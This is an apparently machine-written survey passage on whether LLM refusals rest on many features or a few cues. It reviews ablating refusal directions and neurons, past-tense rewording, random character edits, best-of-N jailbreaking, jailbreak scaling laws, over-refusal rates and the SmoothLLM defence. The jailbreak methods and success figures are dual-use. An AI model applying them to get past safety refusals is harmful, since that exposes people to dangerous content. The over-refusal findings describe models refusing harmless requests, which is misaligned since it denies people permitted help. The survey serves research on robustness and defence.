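The quality of the approximation depends on the features available to the model. The theorems about transformers measure simplicity in terms of input tokens, but safety training starts from a pretrained model that already computes many features. If one of these tracks harm closely, a refusal function of degree 1 in that feature could be an excellent approximation. If the closest features are particular words or a typical style of request, an equally simple function will be a poor approximation.

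## Whether refusal rests on many features or a few cues

According to premise 1, a conjunction of many features triggers refusal. This is possible in theory because transformers can learn a long AND, but only experiments on trained models can show whether refusal works this way.

Refusals may instead fail because they depend on too few features, such as certain words or a certain form, which rewording can remove while keeping the harm. Both explanations predict that small changes will undo refusals, but they call for opposite fixes. A model that refuses only when many conditions all hold should require fewer of them, while a model that relies on too few cues should consider more of the prompt.

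### One direction that turns refusal on and off

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* looked for one direction in this space that controls refusal. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If r is this difference scaled to length 1 and h is the model's activation, then

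h − (r · h) r

is the same activation with the refusal direction removed. Adding a multiple of r to h strengthens the direction instead.

The researchers tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones, in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers say it is unclear what the direction represents.

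This doesn't refute premise 1, because the direction may carry only the result of a longer calculation, such as an AND computed in earlier layers. Removing the direction would then stop the refusal no matter how many features went into the AND.

*PolySAE* (2026), a method for finding features in activations, also separates reading features from combining them. It reads each feature along a single direction but uses products of features to reconstruct the activations. Features can therefore interact even when each one is read linearly.

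### Fifty neurons and a refusal template

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the individual neurons behind refusals. They started with the refusal gap, which compares the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. The gap is the average score of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average score of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". Its sign correctly predicted the model's behaviour on 94–100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

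They then swapped neighbouring letters in the dangerous words of each prompt and ran the model again. For every neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation by its effect on the refusal gap, and ranked the neurons by the product.

In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 350,208 such neurons, the top 50 were all in the last seven of its 36 layers. Disabling them cut the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used in the search and by 57% on 200 new ones. Disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2%. Copying the top 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless ones made the model refuse all six.

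However, disabling the neurons rarely made the model helpful to an attacker. On 520 harmful requests, it changed the format of 80% of the replies. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning, for example that the request was illegal and unethical. Another 96 replies became hedged and hard to classify. The model complied with only three requests, each time with a disclaimer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control which kind of refusal the model gives, and that the warnings come from knowledge acquired in pretraining. The warnings persisted even when they disabled 500 neurons.

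One result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. On the 16 prompts used in the search, disabling the 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into what the paper counts as compliance. That test generated only 60 tokens per reply, and it may have counted as compliance a reply that gave a warning without the stock refusal.

The researchers work at Palo Alto Networks, whose security research group, Unit 42, publicly presented the study as evidence that refusal "lives in a thin template layer". Unit 42's summary includes the 80% figure but omits that the model complied in three of 520 cases, so a reader could easily conclude that disabling 50 neurons jailbreaks the model.

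The results suggest that these neurons act more like weighted votes than a conjunction. If they formed a conjunction, disabling any one neuron would end the refusal, and disabling a second would make no further difference. In Qwen3-4B, disabling the top ten neurons cut the gap by only 2% on new prompts, and the effect of disabling a pair was almost exactly the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone. The effects add partly because neurons in the same layer don't affect one another. Each neuron could still respond to a conjunction of earlier features.

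Other models are organised differently. Disabling the top 50 neurons cut the refusal gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. In the Llama model, disabling larger sets of neurons had up to 37% more effect than the sum of their separate contributions.

### Several independent directions

Later research found that refusal has more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to search for these directions. Adding such a direction should make a model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, with little effect on its other replies.

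"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of every mixture of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. The basic directions each controlled refusal, and the sampled mixtures generally did too, though less reliably in the larger cones.

Directions at right angles to each other may not work independently, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where removing one leaves the strength of the others unchanged in every layer. They found several, and removing any one of them undid some refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once undid more refusals, and removing four or more undid more than removing the original single direction.

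The result lies between what an AND and an OR of these independent signals would produce. Under an AND, removing any one signal would undo every refusal, while under an OR, removing one would do nothing as long as another remained active. A weighted sum with a cutoff would fit this result, and so would a rule in which different prompts rely on different signals.

These directions can affect refusal even when no one edits the model's activations. Text optimised with GCG to suppress one of them jailbroke the model 36% of the time when added to a prompt.

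*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests with too little detail. Each category had its own direction, and the safety directions were more like one another than the rest were. Yet steering a model along any of the directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the categories share, and finds that other features shape the style of each kind of refusal.

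### Interactions and backups

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied how refusal features interact in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features chosen from many thousands. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features whose removal would jailbreak the model. They found such a set for 70% of the prompts with Llama and 33% with Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features jailbroke Llama on no prompts and Gemma on five.

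Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts where removing them mattered. When the researchers removed only the active ones, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 for Llama and from about 280 to 103 for Gemma. They attribute the drop to backup features, which stay inactive until other features are removed and then help restore the refusal. An AND rule, which needs every feature, would have no backups, so this is evidence that refusal follows a rule with redundant features.

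Prakash and colleagues also report that refusal features interact non-linearly. To find more features related to refusal, they trained a classifier that uses both single features and products of pairs. Removing only the features found this way jailbroke Llama on 330 of the 372 prompts, while removing those chosen by an additive classifier jailbroke it on only 101. But the first method picked features similar to those already known to matter and the second picked those with the largest weights, so the gap may come from how the features were selected rather than from interactions. In Gemma, removing the features from the first method worked on only eight prompts. Products of pairs also can't reveal a conjunction of ten features.

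Kirch and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed. On familiar types of attack, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models, where guessing would give 50%. On attack types left out of training, they often did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. This suggests that different attacks disturb different features, as one would expect if each attack breaks a different condition of an AND or hides a different cue. Using non-linear probes to change activations also affected compliance more reliably than using linear ones, which is consistent with an AND but also with many other non-linear functions.

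The account of refusal closest to a long conjunction, in which many conditions must all hold, comes from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*. They compared about 32,500 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model. A flat boundary seemed to separate harmful from harmless activations with 100 prompts of each type, but not with 5,000. They propose that the model refuses while an activation stays inside a closed region, and that jailbreaks push the activation out of that region.

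They then treat an activation as inside the region if every one of its coordinates is within its usual range, so thousands of conditions must all hold. A defence based on this idea pulls outlying coordinates back towards their average. It blocked over 98% of jailbreaks on average across several attacks and reduced general ability by less than 2%.

The defence's success doesn't show that one coordinate out of range is enough to undo a refusal. Gao and colleagues used the condition on every coordinate to approximate the region, which they couldn't measure directly. Their main evidence for a closed region is that large random shifts sharply reduced refusals, but such shifts move all the coordinates at once and may also disrupt the model's processing of the request.

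### Cues that stand in for harm

The rival explanation, that refusal rests on a few cues, draws on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts that look dangerous. If refusal required many features to be present at once (a long AND), over-refusal would be rare, because a harmless prompt would need to have all of them. A rule based on one cue would often refuse harmless prompts, such as the question about who invented dynamite.

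Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, measured over-refusal in nine models. They took 2,000 prompts from over-refusal tests, generated five rewordings of each, and kept the rewordings that automatic checks rated as similar in meaning and acceptably safe. The models received about 10,700 prompts in all.

They also scored how strongly each refusal conflicted with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. The score combines differences in token representations, token probabilities and perplexity, which measures how unexpected the model finds a text. A refusal counts as confused if its score is at least 0.75. The table gives results for seven of the models:

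| Model | Prompts refused | Refusals scored as confused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Llama 2, from 2023, refused most of the prompts, which is consistent with a refusal rule based on crude cues. The later models refused far fewer, so over-refusal was no longer common by 2025, at least on this test.

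The last column is weaker evidence. The accepted prompts most similar to a refused prompt may not be rewordings of it, so the column does not count rewordings that received opposite answers. The average score also varied only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models, so the cutoff of 0.75 turns small differences in score into large differences in the percentage.

If surface cues drive refusals, risky-looking wording should raise the refusal rate even when the meaning stays the same. Anonto and colleagues report Mistral 7B's refusal rates for rewordings that were close in meaning to the original but shared few of its characters. The model refused 18 of the 183 rewordings that looked risky (9.8%) and 11 of the 171 that didn't (6.4%). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

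In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion put harmful requests into the past tense, so that a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the same thing. With up to 20 rewordings per request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. Adding past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data taught it to refuse such requests, which suggests that the original safety training had not covered them.

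Putting a request in the past tense keeps the dangerous noun, so the models can't have been relying on that word alone. They may have relied on a different surface cue, the form of a direct request for instructions. But asking for instructions could equally be one of many conditions that must all hold for a refusal, and the past tense would break that condition too. A single successful rewording fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many other single changes also prevent a refusal.

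### Recognising harm without refusing

A jailbreak could work by stopping the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or by stopping it from refusing once it has. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the prompt, after the special tokens that end the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. When the model accepts a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction still resemble those for other harmful requests.

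To test whether these signals have different effects, the researchers took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it made the model refuse ordinary prompts.

Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal identified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%. In such cases the model has a better indicator of harm than the one it uses to refuse. This supports a version of the cue explanation in which the cues are internal and the refusal signal is only loosely related to harm.

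But the harmfulness signal may itself be partly a surface cue. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the instruction's last token explained the readings along a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. So a reading at the last word of "How do I make dynamite?" may reflect that word more than the whole request. The experiment with the appended question is less vulnerable to this problem because it changes the signal and observes the effect.

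Some jailbreaks weaken the model's judgement of harm as well as its refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both signals before the model starts its reply, and it describes a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions together. The method improved safety without reducing general ability. If a weak link between recognising harm and refusing causes some jailbreaks, this training is a natural remedy, and it doesn't require changing how many features the model uses to recognise harm.

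### The first few tokens

The decision to refuse also depends heavily on the start of the reply. The refusal gap in *Perturbation Probing* uses only the first token's scores, yet it almost always predicted what the model then did. In *No, Of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues studied attacks that weaken a model's safety by retraining it on harmless data. Many of these attacks worked by removing refusals from the first few tokens. The researchers blocked them by taking those tokens from a model with its safety training intact and letting the retrained model continue from there.

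The required format of an answer can suppress refusal for the same reason. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports this effect for multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where a single-letter reply has no room for the usual opening of a refusal.

This weakness doesn't favour either explanation, but it can make a refusal look more fragile than the judgement behind it, because a change that affects only the opening words may leave that judgement intact. Qwen3-4B usually still warned about the request after losing its stock refusal.

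### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Suppose a harmful prompt has ten features, and researchers can remove each one separately without making the request harmless. They could then count how many of the ten removals undo the refusal:

| Rule for refusing | Single removals that undo the refusal | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features | 10 | Only those with all ten |
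| One cue | 1 | All that contain the cue |
| Either of two cues | 0 | All that contain at least one |
| Six of the ten features | 0 | Those with at least six |

Removing features in pairs would distinguish the last two rules. If either of two cues is enough to trigger the refusal, the only pair whose removal undoes it is those two cues, whereas under the six-of-ten rule, removing any single pair leaves the refusal in place.

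None of the studies of refusal described here ran this experiment on prompts, but the internal experiments are a rough substitute. Backup features, weighted votes and independent directions with cumulative effects are all evidence against a strict AND in the later stages of the calculation. They fit a weighted sum with a cutoff better. Some of the features in that sum may be short conjunctions, such as a dangerous noun together with a request for instructions. Refusals of prompts just above the cutoff would still be fragile.

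The cue explanation has better support, especially for older models, but it doesn't easily explain why newer ones remain vulnerable. Some newer models refuse only a few percent of borderline harmless prompts, and a model that relied on crude cues should refuse more. Their cues may have become more accurate, or training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may have added conditions for refusal that an attacker can remove, as the bias towards simple functions would predict.

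Researchers could test one model before and after training against over-refusal to see whether the training adds conditions for refusal or gives the model a better measure of harm. They would apply the same changes to the same harmful prompts each time and compare how often refusals flip. Added conditions should raise the flip rate as over-refusal falls, while a better measure of harm could reduce over-refusal without making the remaining refusals easier to undo.

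## What random noise does to refusals in tests

Tests with random edits show how often refusals flip under noise, and so whether refusal behaves like a long conjunction.

### Random edits to the prompt

Vega and colleagues made 25 random edits of each of 450 harmful requests and tested them on 17 models from 2024 or earlier, with the models' random sampling turned off. For the models with safety training, the share of requests that got past refusals rose by about 11 to 21 percentage points with the edits.

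A long conjunction would have done much worse. If refusal needed ten features and each edit removed each of them with probability 5%, the flip rate would be 40% per edit, and practically every request would break within 25 edits. A flip rate of only 0.5–1% per edit, the same for every request, is enough to break 11–21% of them at least once. For a conjunction of ten features to have a flip rate that low, an edit could remove each feature at most about 0.1% of the time. So either refusals don't depend on long conjunctions, or most typos leave the model's features intact. (Some refusals may also have given way to useless answers, which don't count as successes.)

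Changing characters within the request broke more refusals than inserting a random string. We would expect this if noise works by corrupting features. An inserted string leaves every word of the request in place, so a refusal rule that needs certain features should still trigger, but a changed character can damage a word that carries one of them.

Vega and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on tokens. A typo changes a word's tokens, while an inserted string leaves most of the original tokens alone. A request with typos may then keep its meaning for the model but look unlike the examples in the model's safety training.

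Both explanations must account for why the model still answered the request. If a typo had removed the "dynamite" feature altogether, the model couldn't have explained how to make dynamite, so whatever the typo damaged must matter more for refusing than for answering. That fits a refusal rule that depends on particular tokens, and the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It is harder to reconcile with a rule based on a conjunction of features that the model also needs to answer.

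### Noise inside the model

Noise can also enter after the model has read the prompt. In 2025, Shahani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the activations of several open models, a setup close to the real-valued version of the theory. Harmful output rose by up to 27%, while the models' reasoning stayed largely intact.

The result on reasoning matters because enough noise ruins everything a model does, including its refusals. An increase in harmful output shows that refusal is especially sensitive only if other abilities survive the same level of noise. The evidence is mixed, since *XBreaking* (2025) reports that more internal noise typically made replies less relevant as well as less safe.

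The effect of noise also depends on the layer. According to *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025), training with noise in a model's safety-sensitive layers made it safer, but training with noise in other layers did little for safety and noticeably reduced general ability. A comparison that adds noise to only one layer could therefore make either refusal or reasoning look more fragile.

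Comparing refusal with reasoning isn't quite fair. Tests of harmful output mostly use requests that the model refuses, so if noise changes the results, it will almost always increase compliance. Reasoning tests include problems the model gets wrong, and noise occasionally corrects a wrong answer. A model can also recover from a reasoning error several steps later, whereas refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply.

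A better control would be another yes-or-no decision that the model makes at the start of its reply, tested only on prompts where it originally decided correctly. Researchers could also check how often the same noise makes the model refuse harmless requests. If noise just blurs the boundary between refusing and complying, those refusals should become more common too. If it mostly removes refusals, that would suggest the model refuses only when several features are present, since noise removes one feature more easily than it adds all the missing ones.

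This kind of noise can occur without an attacker. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists hardware faults and quantisation among the changes that may weaken safety behaviour. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run.

### Thousands of tries

If each independent try has a 1% chance of flipping a refusal, the chance of at least one flip in 100 tries is 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 tries, a model would need a flip rate of about one in a million.

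In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with a new random combination of character edits each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, complied with 0.6% of the unedited requests when asked once. With edits, it complied at least once with 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and the most resistant of the eight models tested reached about 50%.

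The researchers read every output that the automatic judge had flagged, which removes most of the false positives from repeated tries. However, they counted a reply as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

The requests must have differed enormously in their flip rates. Random noise succeeded on 41% of them within 100 tries, which would imply a flip rate of about 0.5% per try if every request had the same rate. At that rate, practically no request would survive 10,000 tries, but 22% did. A request needs a flip rate of about 0.007% to have an even chance of surviving that many. Models also largely agreed on which requests were hardest to break, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so much of the variation comes from the request and not from the particular model.

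Hughes and colleagues then took the edited prompts that had worked and ran each one another 100 times. At the original temperature, these prompts worked again 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with four other models in between. (The paper gives several averages that disagree with one another, so the figures for individual models are safer.)

To interpret these reuse rates, let p be the chance that a particular edit of a request produces compliance. An attacker who stops at the first success is more likely to stop at an edit with a high p, so for a given request

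expected reuse rate = average of p² / average of p,

where both averages are over all edits. If edits made no difference, a request with a 0.5% chance per try would have a reuse rate of 0.5%. The much higher rates show that some edits greatly increased the chance of compliance. They seldom made it certain, however, so luck in the model's sampling also helped.

At temperature 0, where the model picks its most likely next token, the prompts that had once succeeded tended to either work or fail nearly every time. Their average success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 52%, so for about half of them the model's most likely reply was still a refusal.

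### Flips without any change to the prompt

We can measure how much the edits contribute by comparing them with repeated tries at the unedited request. In 500 tries at the same temperature, Hughes and colleagues used edits to get three leading models to comply with 24%, 56% and 68% of requests, between 3.5 and 22 times as many as without edits. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the final success rate by 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. So in most of these models, noise in the prompt contributed more to these successes than randomness in the sampling.

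Vega and colleagues found a smaller benefit from editing the prompt, which mostly made little difference once their models sampled replies at random. They tested different models and made 25 tries instead of 500, so the two results may be compatible. Sampling alone might get a model to comply with the easiest requests within a few tries, while harder requests might succeed only with an unusual edit.

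In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied only the sampling. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got replies with different labels.

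Much of this variation involved partial compliance. Across the four models, an average of 25% of prompts changed label, but this fell to 18% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11% when it counted as refusal.

Even at temperature 0, where the five replies to a prompt should have been identical, labels changed for 5–12% of prompts, compared with 13–24% at temperature 1. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to only 18% of prompts, probably because of tiny rounding differences between runs. When Qwen's five replies were identical, the judge also gave them different labels for 6% of prompts.

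Even at temperature 0, a model can flip between refusing and complying when the prompt hasn't changed, so a flip after an edit may not come from the edit. To find out how many flips the edits cause, researchers need to run the unedited prompt as many times as the edited ones and subtract the flips that happen without an edit.

### Requests with unpredictable refusals

In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) divide prompts into three groups by how likely the model is to comply. The model reliably refuses one group and reliably complies with another. The third group is an "instability band" between these two, where the same prompt can receive either response.

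Wu and colleagues looked for this band by comparing each harmful query with four increasingly free rewordings and sampling eight replies to each version. For Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, the share of queries with at least one unsafe reply rose from 2% for the original to 4%, 11%, 56% and 77% as the rewordings became freer. They take this gradual rise as evidence that the model has no sharp boundary.

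The average could change gradually even if each query has a sharp boundary, because queries could cross their boundaries at different levels of rewording. Counting the queries that produce at least one unsafe reply in eight also hides intermediate probabilities, since a query with a 30% chance of an unsafe reply each time has a 94% chance of being counted.

The variation in meaning among the eight replies is more direct evidence. For Qwen3-8B, replies varied most at the second-freest level of rewording and less at the freest, as one would expect if the model went from consistently refusing to sometimes complying to consistently complying as the rewording became freer. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, replies varied most for the original queries and the lightest rewordings.

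These rewordings also seem to move the prompt steadily away from refusal, unlike random noise around a fixed prompt. In Llama 2 7B, a measure of activity along the refusal direction fell from 0.68 for the original queries to 0.08 for the freest rewordings, while the success rate rose from 1% to 42%.

Larsen's repeated samples of the same prompt are better evidence for a band. For about 8% of prompts, the most common label covered only 40–60% of the replies. Most of these prompts asked for copyrighted material. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright prompts had less than 80% agreement between labels, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Some unpredictable refusals may therefore come from an unclear policy and have little to do with how the model combines features. Prompts with obviously dangerous words were slightly more stable, as we would expect if refusal relies on such cues.

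Heverin's rewordings of refused prompts come closest to measuring the refusal flip rate. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.4% of the reworded prompts, and GPT-4.1 with 5.3%.

Only 28% of the prompts for GPT-4o and 32% of those for GPT-4.1 flipped at least once in 25 variants. If every prompt had the model's average flip rate, 67% and 74% would have. Requests for the text of a ransomware note flipped 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never flipped on either. The average flip rate can therefore be 5% even when hardly any prompt has a rate close to that.

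### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate over N tries roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so making ten times as many tries roughly halves the left-hand side. For text prompts, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

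The power law is surprising because the chance that a model refuses a given request on all N independent tries falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests in Hughes's data. The power law appears only in the average over requests, and it comes from requests with very small flip rates. They proved that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b exactly when the density of requests with flip rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) for p near zero.

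This example compares two sets of requests, each with an average flip rate of 1%. In the first set, every request has that rate. In the second, the rate varies between requests, following a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for probabilities) with parameters 0.3 and 30.

| Tries per request | Success if all rates are 1% | Success if rates vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
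| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 66% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 83% |

When the rates vary, the easy requests break early, which leaves the hard ones. Over the last few rows, each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the share of requests that have not yet broken.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution to forecast the success rate. For large N, the share of requests for which no try has succeeded is proportional to N^(−α), where α is the distribution's first parameter (0.3 in the example). From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

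The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1 mini, random edits did worse than a trained attack after one try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that growth can change from a power law to an exponential. Their tries are repeated samples from one prompt, with or without an optimised string added, so they measure sampling randomness and not random edits. Without the string, the share of requests surviving k tries falls like k^(−ν). With a strong enough string, it falls like

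k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where ν and μ are constants. The exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe reply. For example, if no request has less than a 1% chance, at most 37% of requests can survive 100 tries, and at most 0.004% can survive 1,000. Without such a minimum, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety and the power law continues. In the experiments, an added string produced exponential growth in Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

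Halder and colleagues also derive both patterns from a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible replies fall into clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added string makes the unsafe clusters more likely. A weak string leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, but a strong one makes unsafe replies possible for every request.

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and this reading of the exponential. In Biroli's barrier model, the chance that a reply to request b with edit a is unsafe is

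p(b,a) = e^(−α_b − η/T),

with an upper limit of 1. Here α_b is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is a further barrier drawn at random for each edit, and T is the temperature. With one reply per edit, only the average of p(b,a) over the edits affects the success curve, so the curve's shape depends entirely on how these averages differ between requests.

In this model, the logarithms of the averages roughly follow a bell curve. Requests with extremely small flip rates are then rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising with more tries. Biroli tested this on five open models, mostly by adding Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 within several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

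The fitted values for the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B imply a median flip rate of about 1.2%. About one request in six has a rate below 0.2%, and about one in six is above 7%. Biroli chose the strength of the noise to produce average rates of 1–5%, so the overall level isn't a finding about the model. The rates also overstate harm. In a blind human check on a smaller Qwen model, only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful. With a stricter judge, the flip rates were lower, but the exponent still rose.

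Biroli attributes the switch to exponential growth to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once the others have broken, the remaining curve is that request's own exponential. When the data was randomly subsampled, the switch came later in larger subsets, as expected if this explanation is right.

The same effect could explain at least part of what Halder and colleagues observed. An optimised string that raises the flip rate of every request also raises that of the hardest one, so the switch to an exponential comes after fewer tries. Researchers could test this by repeating the attack with many more requests. If the string creates a minimum flip rate, the exponential should remain, but if the benchmark's size is responsible, it should take more tries to appear as the benchmark grows.

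### What the curves imply about flip rates

In all of these accounts, refusals differ greatly in how easily they break, and the hardest requests determine what happens over many tries. The accounts differ in how many requests have tiny flip rates. A power law needs a steady supply of them, a bell curve over the logarithms of the flip rates makes the smallest rates much rarer, and a true exponential requires a minimum flip rate above zero.

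None of the experiments can show that a request has a flip rate of zero, because a request with a rate of one in a billion would look the same. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually break any request, but this assumes that the success curve continues beyond the number of tries they made. If 5% of requests never flipped, success would level off at 95%.

None of these studies measured Fourier degree either, and it can't be inferred from their success curves. At a fixed noise level, a flip rate of 1% could come from a refusal that depends on one feature, which noise removes 1% of the time, or from a refusal that needs ten features at once, each of which noise removes 0.1% of the time. The spread of flip rates between requests doesn't help, since requests may differ in how many features they have beyond those needed for a refusal, how easily a typo damages those features,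 or how clearly the developer's policy covers the request.

Testing several noise levels would be more informative. If losing any one feature undoes a refusal, doubling a small amount of noise should roughly double the flip rate. If noise has to remove several features at once, the flip rate should rise much faster. For the six-of-ten rule on a prompt with all ten features, doubling the noise from 5% to 10% raises the flip rate about 26-fold, from 0.006% to 0.16%. This test would need many samples at each noise level. It would also have to measure noise by the number of features damaged, because doubling the number of typos may not double the damage.

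## Averaging over noisy copies as a defence

Random edits to a prompt sometimes undo refusals, but they can also undo attacks. A developer can use this by running the model on several noisy copies of each prompt and acting on the majority result. Whether this smoothing helps depends on whether the attack or the refusal fails at a lower level of noise.

### A filter for high-degree terms

Averaging over noisy copies applies the noise operator in practice. It multiplies every product of k features by ρ^k, so it acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high-degree terms more than low-degree ones.

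A defence must either refuse or comply, so it takes a majority vote over the noisy copies instead of reporting their average. Voting either leaves a conjunction unchanged or replaces it with a rule that always complies. With 5% noise, the two-feature AND averages 0.805 on "How do I make dynamite?" and less than zero on the other three prompts, so a vote over many copies gives the original AND. When a conjunction has enough features, the average is below zero on every prompt, so the vote always complies.

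In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) analyse noise that keeps each feature with probability λ and otherwise removes it. This noise mixes the Fourier terms, so they write the function as a sum of conjunctions instead. They prove that averaging over this noise multiplies the term for a conjunction of k features by λ^k.

They study methods that pick out the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction. On image and text classifiers, mild smoothing (λ of at least ½) often made predictions more stable when further parts of the input were visible, while reducing accuracy only a little. Heavier smoothing reduced it more. The experiments did not include refusals, but the theorem also applies to a refusal that depends on a conjunction.

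### Perturb, query and vote

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SMOOTHLLM*, applies smoothing to jailbreaks in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each, at random. The changes cover the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know which part is the attack.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge label each response as safe or as a jailbreak.
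4. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the safe responses.

Let s be the probability that a single noisy copy gets a safe response. The copies are independent, so the number of safe responses follows a binomial distribution, and

chance of a safe vote = the sum, over every t from N/2 to N, of C(N, t) × s^t × (1 − s)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. If 70% of noisy copies are safe, 11 copies give at least six safe responses about 92% of the time.

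| Chance that one copy is safe | Safe vote with 11 copies | Safe vote with 101 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Voting helps only if more than half of the noisy copies are safe. Below that point, extra copies make things worse.

A tie counts as safe, so two copies give a safe vote 91% of the time when s is 70%. This may explain why one extra query helped so much in the experiments. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the success rate of GCG strings fell from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2, both open models from 2023. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both.

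### Why noise breaks optimised strings

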